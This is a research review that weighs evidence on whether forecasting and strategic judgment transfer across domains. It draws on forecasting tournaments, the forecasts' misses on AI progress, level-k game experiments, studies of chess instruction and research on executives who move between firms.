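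Teams and training are the two factors in the table with a clear causal interpretation, because the project assigned people to them at random. The training took less than an hour and covered topics such as base rates and averaging several estimates. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it consistently improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control group. General rules of reasoning therefore help with political questions. This isn't quite transfer between domains, because both the training and the test were about forecasting.

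### Stability is only partly evidence of shared ability

Suppose a tournament runs for two years, and each year a third of the questions are about Europe, a third about Asia, and a third about oil and currencies. A forecaster who is very good on Asia and average on everything else will beat the average in both years. In a tournament full of such specialists, scores would correlate highly from year to year even if nobody's skill extended beyond a single subject.

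Mellers and colleagues scored forecasters separately on different types of question, sorting the questions by region, by answer format and by how long they stayed open. The correlations between these scores were all positive, so someone who did well on one region tended to do well on others. In each of the three sets, a single factor accounted for what the researchers called a large proportion of the variance.

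This analysis is the project's best evidence that forecasting skill is general, but every question was about world affairs, and most resolved within months. Effort could also produce much of the pattern, since someone who checks the news every morning will forecast better about every region, as will someone with a good team. The analysis supports a shared ability across regions among keen amateur forecasters, but it is no evidence that they could run a company. Superforecasters also do well on laboratory reasoning tasks, which is separate evidence.

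The project's questions were also nearly all about what would happen, rather than what an action would cause. The closest exceptions were the conditional questions. In one, forecasters estimated the chance of another North Korean nuclear test if a UN sanctions committee added names to its list, and the chance if it didn't. A forecaster could reasonably give a higher number for the first case just because new sanctions are a sign of trouble, even without believing they would cause a test. Also, only one of the two cases could happen, so only one estimate could be scored.

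### A one-hour test

Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes on the order of 100 questions, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter Telling the Future by a participant in the Good Judgment Project. For that participant, this took nine months. A 2025 paper of the same name, by a team led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test meant to shorten this process, which explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy.

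The variance here is how much people differ in accuracy, not how predictable the events were, so a test could explain all of it even in a group where everyone forecast badly. Explaining 75% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87. Luck limits how strongly two scores can correlate, so a correlation that high requires either a reliability of at least 0.75 in both measures or a statistical correction for noise.

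The test also includes real forecasting questions, so part of the 75% comes from using forecasts to predict forecasts. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain that people answer with five increasing numbers, which together show how likely they think different values of a future quantity are. According to *Telling the Future*, an earlier version of the whole test explained a little over 60% of the variance, and its reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%. The reasoning tasks can be scored the same day, but the forecasting questions take a month or more because the outcomes have to be known first.

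In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) examined which reasoning tests identify good forecasters. They gave 1,194 people a set of these tests and 36 forecasting questions, all about quantities that change over time. Scores on the full set of tests correlated with forecasting accuracy at about 0.67, which accounts for about 45% of the variance in accuracy.

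The most useful task for its length took two or three minutes and measured "denominator neglect", the tendency to think that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. In a smaller group of 146 people, it correlated with forecasting accuracy at above 0.5. Pattern puzzles and a task about updating probabilities were also informative but took longer. In the pilot study, a 17-minute selection of the tests correlated with accuracy at 0.61, and the full 103-minute set at 0.70. Himmelstein's team found that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating predicted accuracy even after they controlled for general intelligence.

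The reasoning tests appear to predict accuracy far better than intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness did in the Good Judgment Project, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.31. Part of the difference probably arises because the project's volunteers were so alike. If a test correlates at 0.67 with accuracy in a broad population, the correlation falls to about 0.34 in a group whose test scores are 40% as spread out. The forecasting questions may also matter, because extending a series of numbers into the future resembles a reasoning test more than predicting whether a dictator will fall does.

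These tests are best at finding people who make basic mistakes. Merkle and colleagues report that their test generally gave more information about weak performers than about strong ones, and Telling the Future makes the same point about Himmelstein's test. People who scored in the top 20% on Himmelstein's test were about as good at forecasting as superforecasters, but about a third of superforecasters did not score above the 75th percentile. A government could use the test to screen out poor forecasters, but it would be much less useful for choosing among good ones.

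### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about the Good Judgment Project is that its superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information by about 30%. If that were right, it would be striking evidence that general skill matters more than both specialist knowledge and access to secrets.

The comparison behind it was much narrower, as technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb found in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). It came from a study by Goldstein and colleagues of 139 questions that both groups had answered. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, while the project's forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The study had no superforecaster-only group, which the company Good Judgment confirmed in March 2022 after a commenter pointed it out.

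The result also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts:

- A plain average of the volunteers was notably worse than the analysts' market.
- The volunteers' own prediction market did about as well as the analysts'.
- The project's best algorithm beat the analysts by the famous 30%. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast toward 0 or 1.

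The researchers chose that algorithm after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it. Nobody combined the analysts' forecasts in the same way, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about who forecasts better, although it is good evidence that clever averaging improves accuracy.

The analysts may not have been forecasting within their specialties. They chose their own questions, and a commenter who had co-written a paper on geopolitical forecasting noted that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Secrecy also limits who can trade on a classified market, and markets with few traders tend to be less accurate.

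Secret information should lower the best achievable Brier score, yet the two markets tied. If analysts with that information did no better than volunteers reading the news, then either it had little relevance to these questions or their market's prices did not reflect it.

technicalities and colleagues found surprisingly few other studies that put forecasters against experts. The one they thought best found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. An unpublished extension of another study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reach a compatible view from a different direction. They rank five kinds of evidence about who will forecast well, roughly by strength. Past accuracy comes first and expertise last.

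### When specialists do better

There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are over a decade or more. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, most arguments on the subject rely on a few old predictions that look brilliant or foolish in hindsight.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) is one of the few proper tests of long-range forecasting. It examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

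A plausible explanation is that a weapons program takes many years and requires reactors, enrichment plants and engineers, which a specialist knows how to look for. Borders often change when a state suddenly collapses, and decades of studying the state may not help much in predicting when that will happen. If that is right, specialist knowledge helps most where the process is slow and leaves evidence that outsiders can't interpret. The generalists weren't proven forecasters, though, so we don't know how superforecasters would have done.

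From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be luck. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

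The public's score makes the tie more informative because it shows that the questions could separate good forecasters from poor ones. But 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

Like Tetlock's experts decades earlier, individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

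The institute had hoped that such scores would help show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but so far they haven't. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of various risks by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. A government seeking advice about the distant future couldn't have used these records to decide which side to believe.

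### The miss on AI

The most striking errors in that tournament were about AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
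| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the Brier scores are about 0.82 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Both groups would have scored better by forecasting 50% on every question, which gives a score of 0.25.

More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached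 $100 billion by July.

Todd was one of the forecasters and chose which predictions to discuss, so this is less rigorous than a tournament. It does include Todd's own failures. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

The obvious explanation is that superforecasters didn't know enough about AI. Specialists might have understood how quickly computing power was growing, or that benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first and then very fast. The experts' higher probabilities fit this explanation, as does an older Open Philanthropy analysis of forecasts on the site Metaculus, which found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks and done worse on AI questions than on the site's questions as a whole.

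Yet people who knew the field still made very large errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Specialists have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, which they later revised to about 75%.

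Another possibility is that all these misses came from one mistake. The same advances in language models pushed up all four results in the table, so a forecaster who misjudged the general pace would get every one wrong. A set of n related questions provides about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If ρ is 0.8, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones. On that view, the superforecasters were badly wrong once in 2022, which will happen a few times to anyone with a long enough record.

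The single-bet account doesn't explain the later forecasts well. By 2025 superforecasters had seen three years of surprises, mostly in the same direction, and their forecasts were still too low. People who are good at updating should have corrected more.

On the tournament's climate technology questions, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters were closer to the truth. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60, but the actual figure was 0.01. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. Most forecasters also expected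 AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they have been right.

This seems the most convincing explanation, though it rests on a handful of questions. Expecting little change usually works well, as the success of the "no change" rule shows, but superforecasters may have lacked the knowledge to tell when it wouldn't. The problem may also be worse over longer periods. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

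## Laboratory experiments on judgment and strategic play

The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters for their accuracy in forecasting world events, which doesn't show whether they have better judgment in other respects. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested this with two online surveys of laboratory tasks, six months apart. They compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates who had never forecast anything. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186.

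### Superforecasters on laboratory tasks

Some of the tasks tested coherence, which means following the rules of logic and probability. In one, a device screens engine parts for cracks. Of every 1,000 parts, 10 have a crack, and the device flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 10 of the 990 uncracked parts. The question is how likely a flagged part is to have a crack.

The right answer is 9/19, or about 47%, because the device flags 19 parts and only 9 of them have a crack. People are tempted to say 90% because the device catches nine cracks in ten. Among the superforecasters, 46% came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 19% of ordinary forecasters and 6% of undergraduates.

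The table gives the share of each group that answered correctly on this and five other tasks.

| Task | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which jar a cookie came from | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Chance of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
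| Declining a test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Choosing the two most useful facts about an intercepted message | 41% | 36% | 32% |

The differences on the intercepted message were small enough to be due to chance, and random guessing would have been right a third of the time.

Superforecasters who got a probability problem wrong were usually as far off as anyone else who got it wrong. So their advantage seems to come from knowing the right method, or bothering to use it, more than from better intuition about probabilities.

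The other tasks measured consistency (judging similar cases alike) and discrimination (judging different cases differently). People read statements such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal" and gave the lowest and highest probabilities that "likely" could mean, along with their best estimate. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges. In the second survey, their range for "almost certain" was 20 percentage points wide on average, compared with 32 for ordinary forecasters and 39 for undergraduates. Superforecasters also placed "almost certain" and "almost impossible" further apart. The event described affected how all three groups interpreted the phrase to about the same degree.

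Superforecasters therefore did as well as or better than the other groups on every measure, but the groups differed in more than forecasting skill. The forecasters were 37 on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20 and had none. Ordinary forecasters are a fairer comparison, but they had worked alone and without training in probability, while the superforecasters had worked in elite teams that reviewed their own successes and failures. The superforecasters took the surveys after becoming superforecasters, so the practice may have taught them some of what the surveys measured.

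Mellers and colleagues also asked whether good judgment is a single skill. Across all participants, scores for coherence, consistency and discrimination correlated at between 0.08 and 0.39, with an average of 0.20. Some of this correlation may come from pooling three groups that differed in age and education. A combined score distinguished superforecasters from the rest more strongly, with correlations of 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for unreliable measurement raised these to 0.73 and 0.84. The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more unified than people had thought.

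The correction is somewhat doubtful because it treats all disagreement among the parts of a score as noise. It implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.40 and 0.51, which the researchers estimated from how well the parts of each score agreed with one another. But parts can also disagree because they measure different abilities. To the extent that happened here, the corrected figures are too high, and the low reliability is itself a reason to doubt that good judgment is a single skill.

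### Decision-making competence

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff studied a similar question using everyday decisions. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), they gave adults from varied backgrounds seven tasks adapted from research on decision errors. One tests whether people rate ground beef differently when the label says "80% lean" rather than "20% fat". Others test whether people keep spending on a failing plan because of the money they have already spent, whether they are overconfident, and whether they can apply a stated rule when choosing between products.

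People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others. They also reported fewer bad outcomes in their lives, from throwing away spoiled groceries to spending a night in jail. This held after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, so the tasks seem to measure something that intelligence tests don't. In a later study led by Parker, scores at age 19 correlated with scores at age 30.

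This is better evidence about decisions than a forecasting tournament can give, because it covers what people chose and how their choices turned out. But people reported their own outcomes, and someone with little money can lose a home to foreclosure after making sensible decisions. The researchers controlled for social background, though such controls are never complete. The tasks also have no opponent, so someone could resist every framing effect and still fail to foresee that a rival will cut its prices.

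### Thinking about what others will do

In a game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel made famous in 1995, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If everyone else works that out, the best guess is 22, and another step gives 15. Further steps bring the best guess closer to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

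The "level-k" model sorts people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. (These levels have nothing to do with the four levels of strategic question in *Can AI Do Strategy?*.)

The average first guess in Nagel's experiment was 36.7. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, ran the game with 72 students and got 36.6. The winning target, two-thirds of the average, was about 24 in both cases, so a player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. Winning depends on judging how far the other players will reason.

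If levels reflect a lasting skill, people should play at similar levels in different games, or at least rank in the same order. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*. In their experiment, 116 students at Ohio State University played ten games from two families and did not see any results until the end.

Four were "undercutting" games. In the simplest, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one lower than the other when the other picks 4 or less. A level 1 player picks 4, a level 2 player picks 3 and a level 3 player picks 2.

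The other six were two-person guessing games. In one, a player guesses between 215 and 815 and tries to hit 1.4 times the opponent's guess, while the opponent guesses between 0 and 650 and tries to hit 0.9 times the player's. A level-1 player expects the opponent to average 325 and guesses 455. A level-2 player guesses about 649.

| Games compared | Students at the same level in both | Expected by chance |
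|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 58% | 26% |
| Two guessing games | 35% | 31% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27% | 29% |

Players' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, barely stable across the guessing games, and uncorrelated between the two families. Knowing which of two players had the higher level in the undercutting games also did not help predict which would have the higher level in the guessing games.

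### Why levels change from game to game

A person's level also depends on what they believe about the other player, so these results don't rule out a general skill at anticipating opponents. Someone who can think four steps ahead should take only two against a level-1 opponent, and people may expect opponents of different levels in different games. In the undercutting games, the students played at higher levels against the classmate with the best scores on a set of quizzes than against the one with the worst. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's levels were more stable across games when they played against computers whose level they knew.

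Thinking ahead also takes effort, and Zhao (2021), in *Essays on Strategic Sophistication*, made it harder by having people memorize something while they played guessing games. The same person's level of strategic reasoning varied across the games, and most people responded to changes in the conditions. The level someone shows is therefore a poor guide to the highest level they could reach.

The model may also fit poorly. In the guessing games that Georganas and colleagues ran, only about 14% of guesses exactly matched what a player above level 0 should choose, and the researchers had to assign the rest to whichever level was statistically closest. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, 49% of guesses matched exactly. Its players had read much longer instructions and passed a test on finding the best reply.

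Georganas and colleagues also changed one guessing game so that a single choice was best whatever the opponent did. Very few students picked it, and play as a whole hardly changed. These students probably weren't working out best replies, so it means little to say they reasoned one or two steps deep. The researchers think people have several rules of thumb for games and that the setting determines which one they use.

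Wang and colleagues tried to read people's reasoning directly instead of inferring it from their choices. Each student wrote a message to persuade a teammate, and research assistants judged the student's level of reasoning from the message. The study compared the two-thirds game with a version of a game in which players choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for undercutting. The students' choices in the two games were uncorrelated (−0.02), but the levels in their messages correlated at about 0.26. There were so few students that this correlation could be due to chance. If it is real, some of the instability in earlier studies came from inferring people's reasoning from a single number.

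*Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that each person reasons at a fixed level. The experiments used five kinds of two-person game and varied each player's payoffs separately. In three of the five, a level-1 player should react to changes in their own payoffs and ignore changes in the rival's, while a level-2 player should do the reverse. In an earlier draft of the paper, only about 20% of people clearly fitted either pattern in any one kind of game, and almost nobody fitted the same pattern in all three. According to the published version, confusion, changing beliefs about opponents and low cognitive ability can't easily explain this.

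This evidence counts heavily against the idea that each person has a fixed depth of reasoning, but much less against a general skill at strategic play. A good player should vary their depth, and reasoning at a higher level doesn't always earn more. In Georganas and colleagues' games, level-2 players had the highest expected earnings because most of their opponents were at level 1.

Earnings are a better measure of skill than levels. Georganas and colleagues worked out what each student could expect to earn across all ten games against every other student. Students who did better on a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers had higher expected earnings. Scores on an IQ quiz, a memory test and a test of reading emotions from people's eyes didn't predict earnings, and one positive result among several tests is weak evidence.

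### Cognitive ability and "strategic IQ"

Other experiments have found clearer links between ability and play. Some economists use the term "strategic IQ" for skill at predicting what other players will do and acting on it. Levine, Bernard and Nagel (2017), in *Strategic Intelligence*, measured strategic IQ separately from analytic skill, the ability to solve abstract problems. They then had the same people compete for cash in a market designed to give nobody better resources or a better position. Earnings varied widely, and both abilities helped predict them.

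This is evidence of shared ability, but the two tasks were similar. Both were short and competitive, with fixed rules and cash prizes.

*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the same two people play repeatedly, each has to choose a plan for the whole series, such as cooperating until the other betrays them. Gill and Rosokha asked people for their plans and their beliefs about other people's plans. Those with higher cognitive ability or more experience reasoned at higher levels.

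Good judgment and deep reasoning can also lead to different choices. Gill, Knepper and colleagues (2024), in *How Cognitive Skills Affect Strategic Behavior*, tested people's analytical intelligence and judgment, and had them play a guessing game with an equilibrium of zero. Analytical intelligence was a main driver of higher-level thinking, but people with better judgment chose zero less often. Avoiding zero can be sensible, because zero is a good choice only when the other players guess very low.

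These results resemble those from forecasting, where intelligence also correlates with accuracy. They suggest that more intelligent people will tend to do better in an unfamiliar game. They don't show how much of the advantage comes from strategic skill rather than general intelligence, and only the market experiment measured the two separately.

### Whether practice in one game helps in another

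All the evidence so far is about people who happen to be good at several things, so it can't establish transfer. David Cooper and John Kagel tested for transfer directly in *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005). In their game, an established firm chooses how much to produce, and a possible rival sees the choice and decides whether to enter the market. The firm can produce more than it otherwise would to look like a tough competitor. Once players had learned the game, Cooper and Kagel changed the payoffs so that the old solution no longer worked.

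People playing alone then played less strategically than beginners. They seem to have learned which move worked without learning why. Two-person teams played more strategically than beginners, possibly because partners had to explain their reasoning to each other. In a later experiment, *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (2008), Cooper and Kagel found that individuals could also carry strategic play from one version of a signaling game to the next. So strategic play can transfer between similar games, but not reliably, and experience sometimes makes people worse.

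Chess is the best-studied test of whether training carries over to quite different skills. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons in schools, covering about 5,200 young people. Those who had lessons ended up about a third of a standard deviation ahead in mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills, which would be a respectable result for any school program.

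But none of the studies had an ideal design. Children may do better after chess lessons because the lessons are new and exciting or an enthusiastic adult is paying attention to them. Researchers can check for this by giving another group a different, equally new activity. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet looked at training in chess, music and working memory, and found that the better the study design, the smaller the benefit. They concluded that training in one field rarely improves performance in a distant one.

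This fits the idea that chess masters rely on learned patterns of pieces, which don't help with fractions. It is also consistent with the success of the Good Judgment Project's training in probability, which taught rules that forecasters could apply directly to their questions, without having to discover them in one field and then recognize them in another. Teaching general rules with examples from the relevant field is probably a better way to improve strategic decisions than teaching chess.

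The studies of chess lessons measured performance in school and on cognitive tests, so they don't directly test whether chess makes anyone a better negotiator or military commander. Their results do make such a benefit less likely, because mathematics seems to be one of the easier subjects for chess skills to carry over to.

### From laboratory games to statecraft

Laboratory games let researchers work out how good each choice was, which is a great advantage over studying real strategy. Georganas and colleagues, for example, could calculate what every student would have earned against all 115 others. Researchers can't rerun a real decision, such as whether to impose sanctions, against many different opponents. In a laboratory game they can also change a single payoff, or tell players something about their opponent, and see what difference it makes.

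Short games are therefore good for finding particular mistakes and their causes. A government that expects its target to keep selling oil to the same buyers after sanctions begin reasons much like a level-1 player, because it assumes the other side won't respond. This mistake is common in the experiments, even when the rules are short and players have good reason to think about the opponent. It is unlikely to be rarer in more complicated situations, although governments have more time and people to catch it.

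The main limitation of these games is that players know the payoffs. In a real standoff, each side has to spend much of its effort finding out what the other wants. If the target's leader would give up half the country's oil revenue for a piece of territory, a sanctions plan that assumes otherwise will fail, even if it is planned five moves ahead. The games also list every option, so they can't test whether a player would think of a better one. Winning them therefore doesn't show that a student or an AI system has either ability.

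The level-k model also predicts groups better than individuals. In the earlier draft, Cooper and colleagues fitted their version of it to four kinds of game and predicted the overall pattern of choices in the fifth quite well, even though most individuals kept changing levels. Such predictions can help a government set a fuel tax, because the differences among millions of drivers partly cancel out. But a government trying to deter an invasion may not be able to predict what a handful of leaders will do, even if it knows how people play on average.

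## Career records of executives, investors and political leaders

Executives, investors and political leaders face difficulties that laboratory games leave out, including unclear payoffs and the need to come up with their own options. If strategic judgment is a general skill, people who decided well in one position should tend to decide well in the next.

A run of successes in one post may be luck. Suppose 1,000 leaders each make six decisions with even odds of success. About 16 of them will succeed every time by chance alone. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 are skilled and succeed 70% of the time, while the other 900 still have even odds. About 12 of the skilled leaders will have a perfect record, and so will about 14 of the others. A leader with a perfect record is therefore slightly more likely to be lucky than skilled, and these 26 leaders will succeed in only about 59% of their next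 decisions.

Results in the next post are a better test, because luck doesn't follow people from job to job.

### Managers who change firms

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked just over 500 top managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked at two firms for at least three years each. The researchers estimated each firm's expected profits, debt and other figures from its own average, the year and features such as its size. They then checked whether, when a manager's first firm had departed from these estimates, the second firm departed in the same direction.

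The table shows how much of the deviation at a manager's first firm reappeared at the second. The last column shows the results of the same test for the three years before the manager arrived.

| Measure | Share that reappeared | Before the manager arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to earnings | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Cash holdings | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Research and development | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Number of acquisitions | 0.49 | −0.02 |
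| Debt | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Return on assets | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Operating return on assets | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The last column tests whether boards hire managers to continue changes already under way. If that were the explanation, the second firm should have started to change before the manager came, but it hadn't.

The last two rows come closest to measuring good judgment. If a manager's first firm earned one percentage point more on its assets than expected, the second tended to earn 0.31 points more than expected. The figure falls to 0.18 for operating cash flow, which is harder to inflate through bookkeeping, so part of the 0.31 may reflect accounting habits. Managers seem to have taken their policies on dividends and cash with them more reliably than their results. But noise in a firm's profits lowers these figures, so lasting differences between managers could be larger than the figures suggest.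 Moving also often meant changing industry, as it did for 63% of the 117 people who went from one chief executive post to another.

Bertrand and Schoar warn that they can't show managers caused any of this, because firms choose whom to hire. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tried to avoid this problem in *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011). In a panel of 8,615 firms, they looked at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, which boards don't time to suit a change of strategy. They found no significant evidence of unusual changes afterwards in growth, investment, debt or profitability. The published version, *Managers with and without Style* (2013), found unusually large policy changes after other departures, particularly where the firm probably had many candidates. That suggests boards pick someone who will make the changes they want. The paper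 concludes that managers don't transfer their styles from one employer to another.

In *Revisiting managerial "style"* (2023), Jarosiewicz and Ross repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and these invented careers "explained" company policies about as well as the real ones. This is probably because a firm's good years come in runs, so any label attached to several consecutive years will seem to explain something. The finding is more direct evidence against the claim that managers account for much of the difference between firms than against the table, which has a separate check.

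In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) again tracked managers who moved between firms and found that managers help explain how exposed a firm is to swings in the whole market. But a taste for risk is different from good judgment. Executives plausibly bring their habits to a new firm, but there is little evidence that they bring success as well.

### How much depends on the chief executive

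Other studies estimate how much of the variation in profits is associated with who the CEO is, after controlling for the year, the industry and the firm. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" are near 15%.

In 2014 Markus Fitza measured the CEO effect, the share of the variation in firms' profits associated with who is chief executive, at 17.7%. He then replaced every profit figure with a random number, kept the same firms and chief executives, and ran the analysis again. The CEO effect should have vanished, but it averaged 13.3% over 100 trials. Fitza concluded that only about 4 or 5 percentage points of the effect could be told apart from chance.

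Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, reran both tests without chief executives who had served only one year. They got 18.0% with real profits and 11.0% with random ones.

The 11% comes from the number of extra terms needed to describe the executives. The sample had 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms, so describing the executives took 2,228 more terms than describing the firms. In pure noise, each extra term explains about one observation's share of the variation by chance. There were 20,348 observations, one for each firm in each year, and 2,228 is 11% of that.

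Fitza subtracts too much, though. Only about half of the variation in real profits is noise, so chance should add only about half of the 11 points to the estimate for real profits. When Quigley and Graffin applied a standard correction for extra terms, executives appeared to account for 13% of the variation in real profits and none of the variation in random ones. A different method, designed for executives grouped within firms and firms within industries, gave 22% and 0.1%.

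Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. The random numbers in the original test were independent, whereas real luck can last. A CEO who takes over an oil company just before five years of high prices will look good for all five. Adjusting for year and industry averages doesn't remove the effect of a boom that affects one industry for part of the period.

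This problem seems too large for the corrections to fix, because they remove only luck that changes from year to year. Short tenures make it worse. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), which covers all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022, treats short tenures as a source of severe error in estimates of any one executive's quality. It therefore compares real changes of chief executive with invented ones at firms where the chief executive stayed.

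Even a true CEO effect of 22% wouldn't show that strategic judgment is a general skill. Few people run two large firms, so the effect could come entirely from skills that work only at one company.

### Whether the skill fits the next job

General Electric was famous for training executives, and other companies often hired them away. Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School studied 20 who left between 1989 and 2001. According to the trade publication Workforce, 17 of the appointments immediately raised the new employer's share price, and the average gain across the group was $1.1 billion. Investors evidently believed the executives' skill would transfer.

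The researchers sorted the executives into cost cutters, growers and managers of cyclical businesses, and checked whether each one's type matched what the new company needed. According to Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a site about the business of law firms, the nine who matched delivered annual returns 14.1 percentage points above trend, while the eleven who didn't delivered returns 39.8 points below it. Steve Bennett was a good match for the software company Intuit, which hired him to drive growth, and its revenue grew by 17% a year over five years. John Trani had managed growth at General Electric but went to the toolmaker Stanley Works, where sales were flat and costs mattered most. Three years later, its returns were 10 points a year below trend.

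Together, these figures imply that the 20 averaged about 15 points a year below trend, despite the enthusiasm when they were hired. But the sample is so small that one company trailing by 90 points would lower the mismatched group's average by about 8 points. Companies in trouble may also be more willing to hire someone with an unusual background, in which case the mismatched executives had harder jobs.

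Hamori et al. (2015) found what looks like the opposite. Companies did worse under people who had already been chief executives elsewhere, and those who came from a related industry or a similar-sized organization did significantly worse than people new to the role. They suggest that old lessons can interfere with a new job, much as Cooper and Kagel's players did worse than beginners once the payoffs changed. Both findings could be right, because the General Electric study matched people to the problem a company faced, and an executive from the same industry may be used to a different problem.

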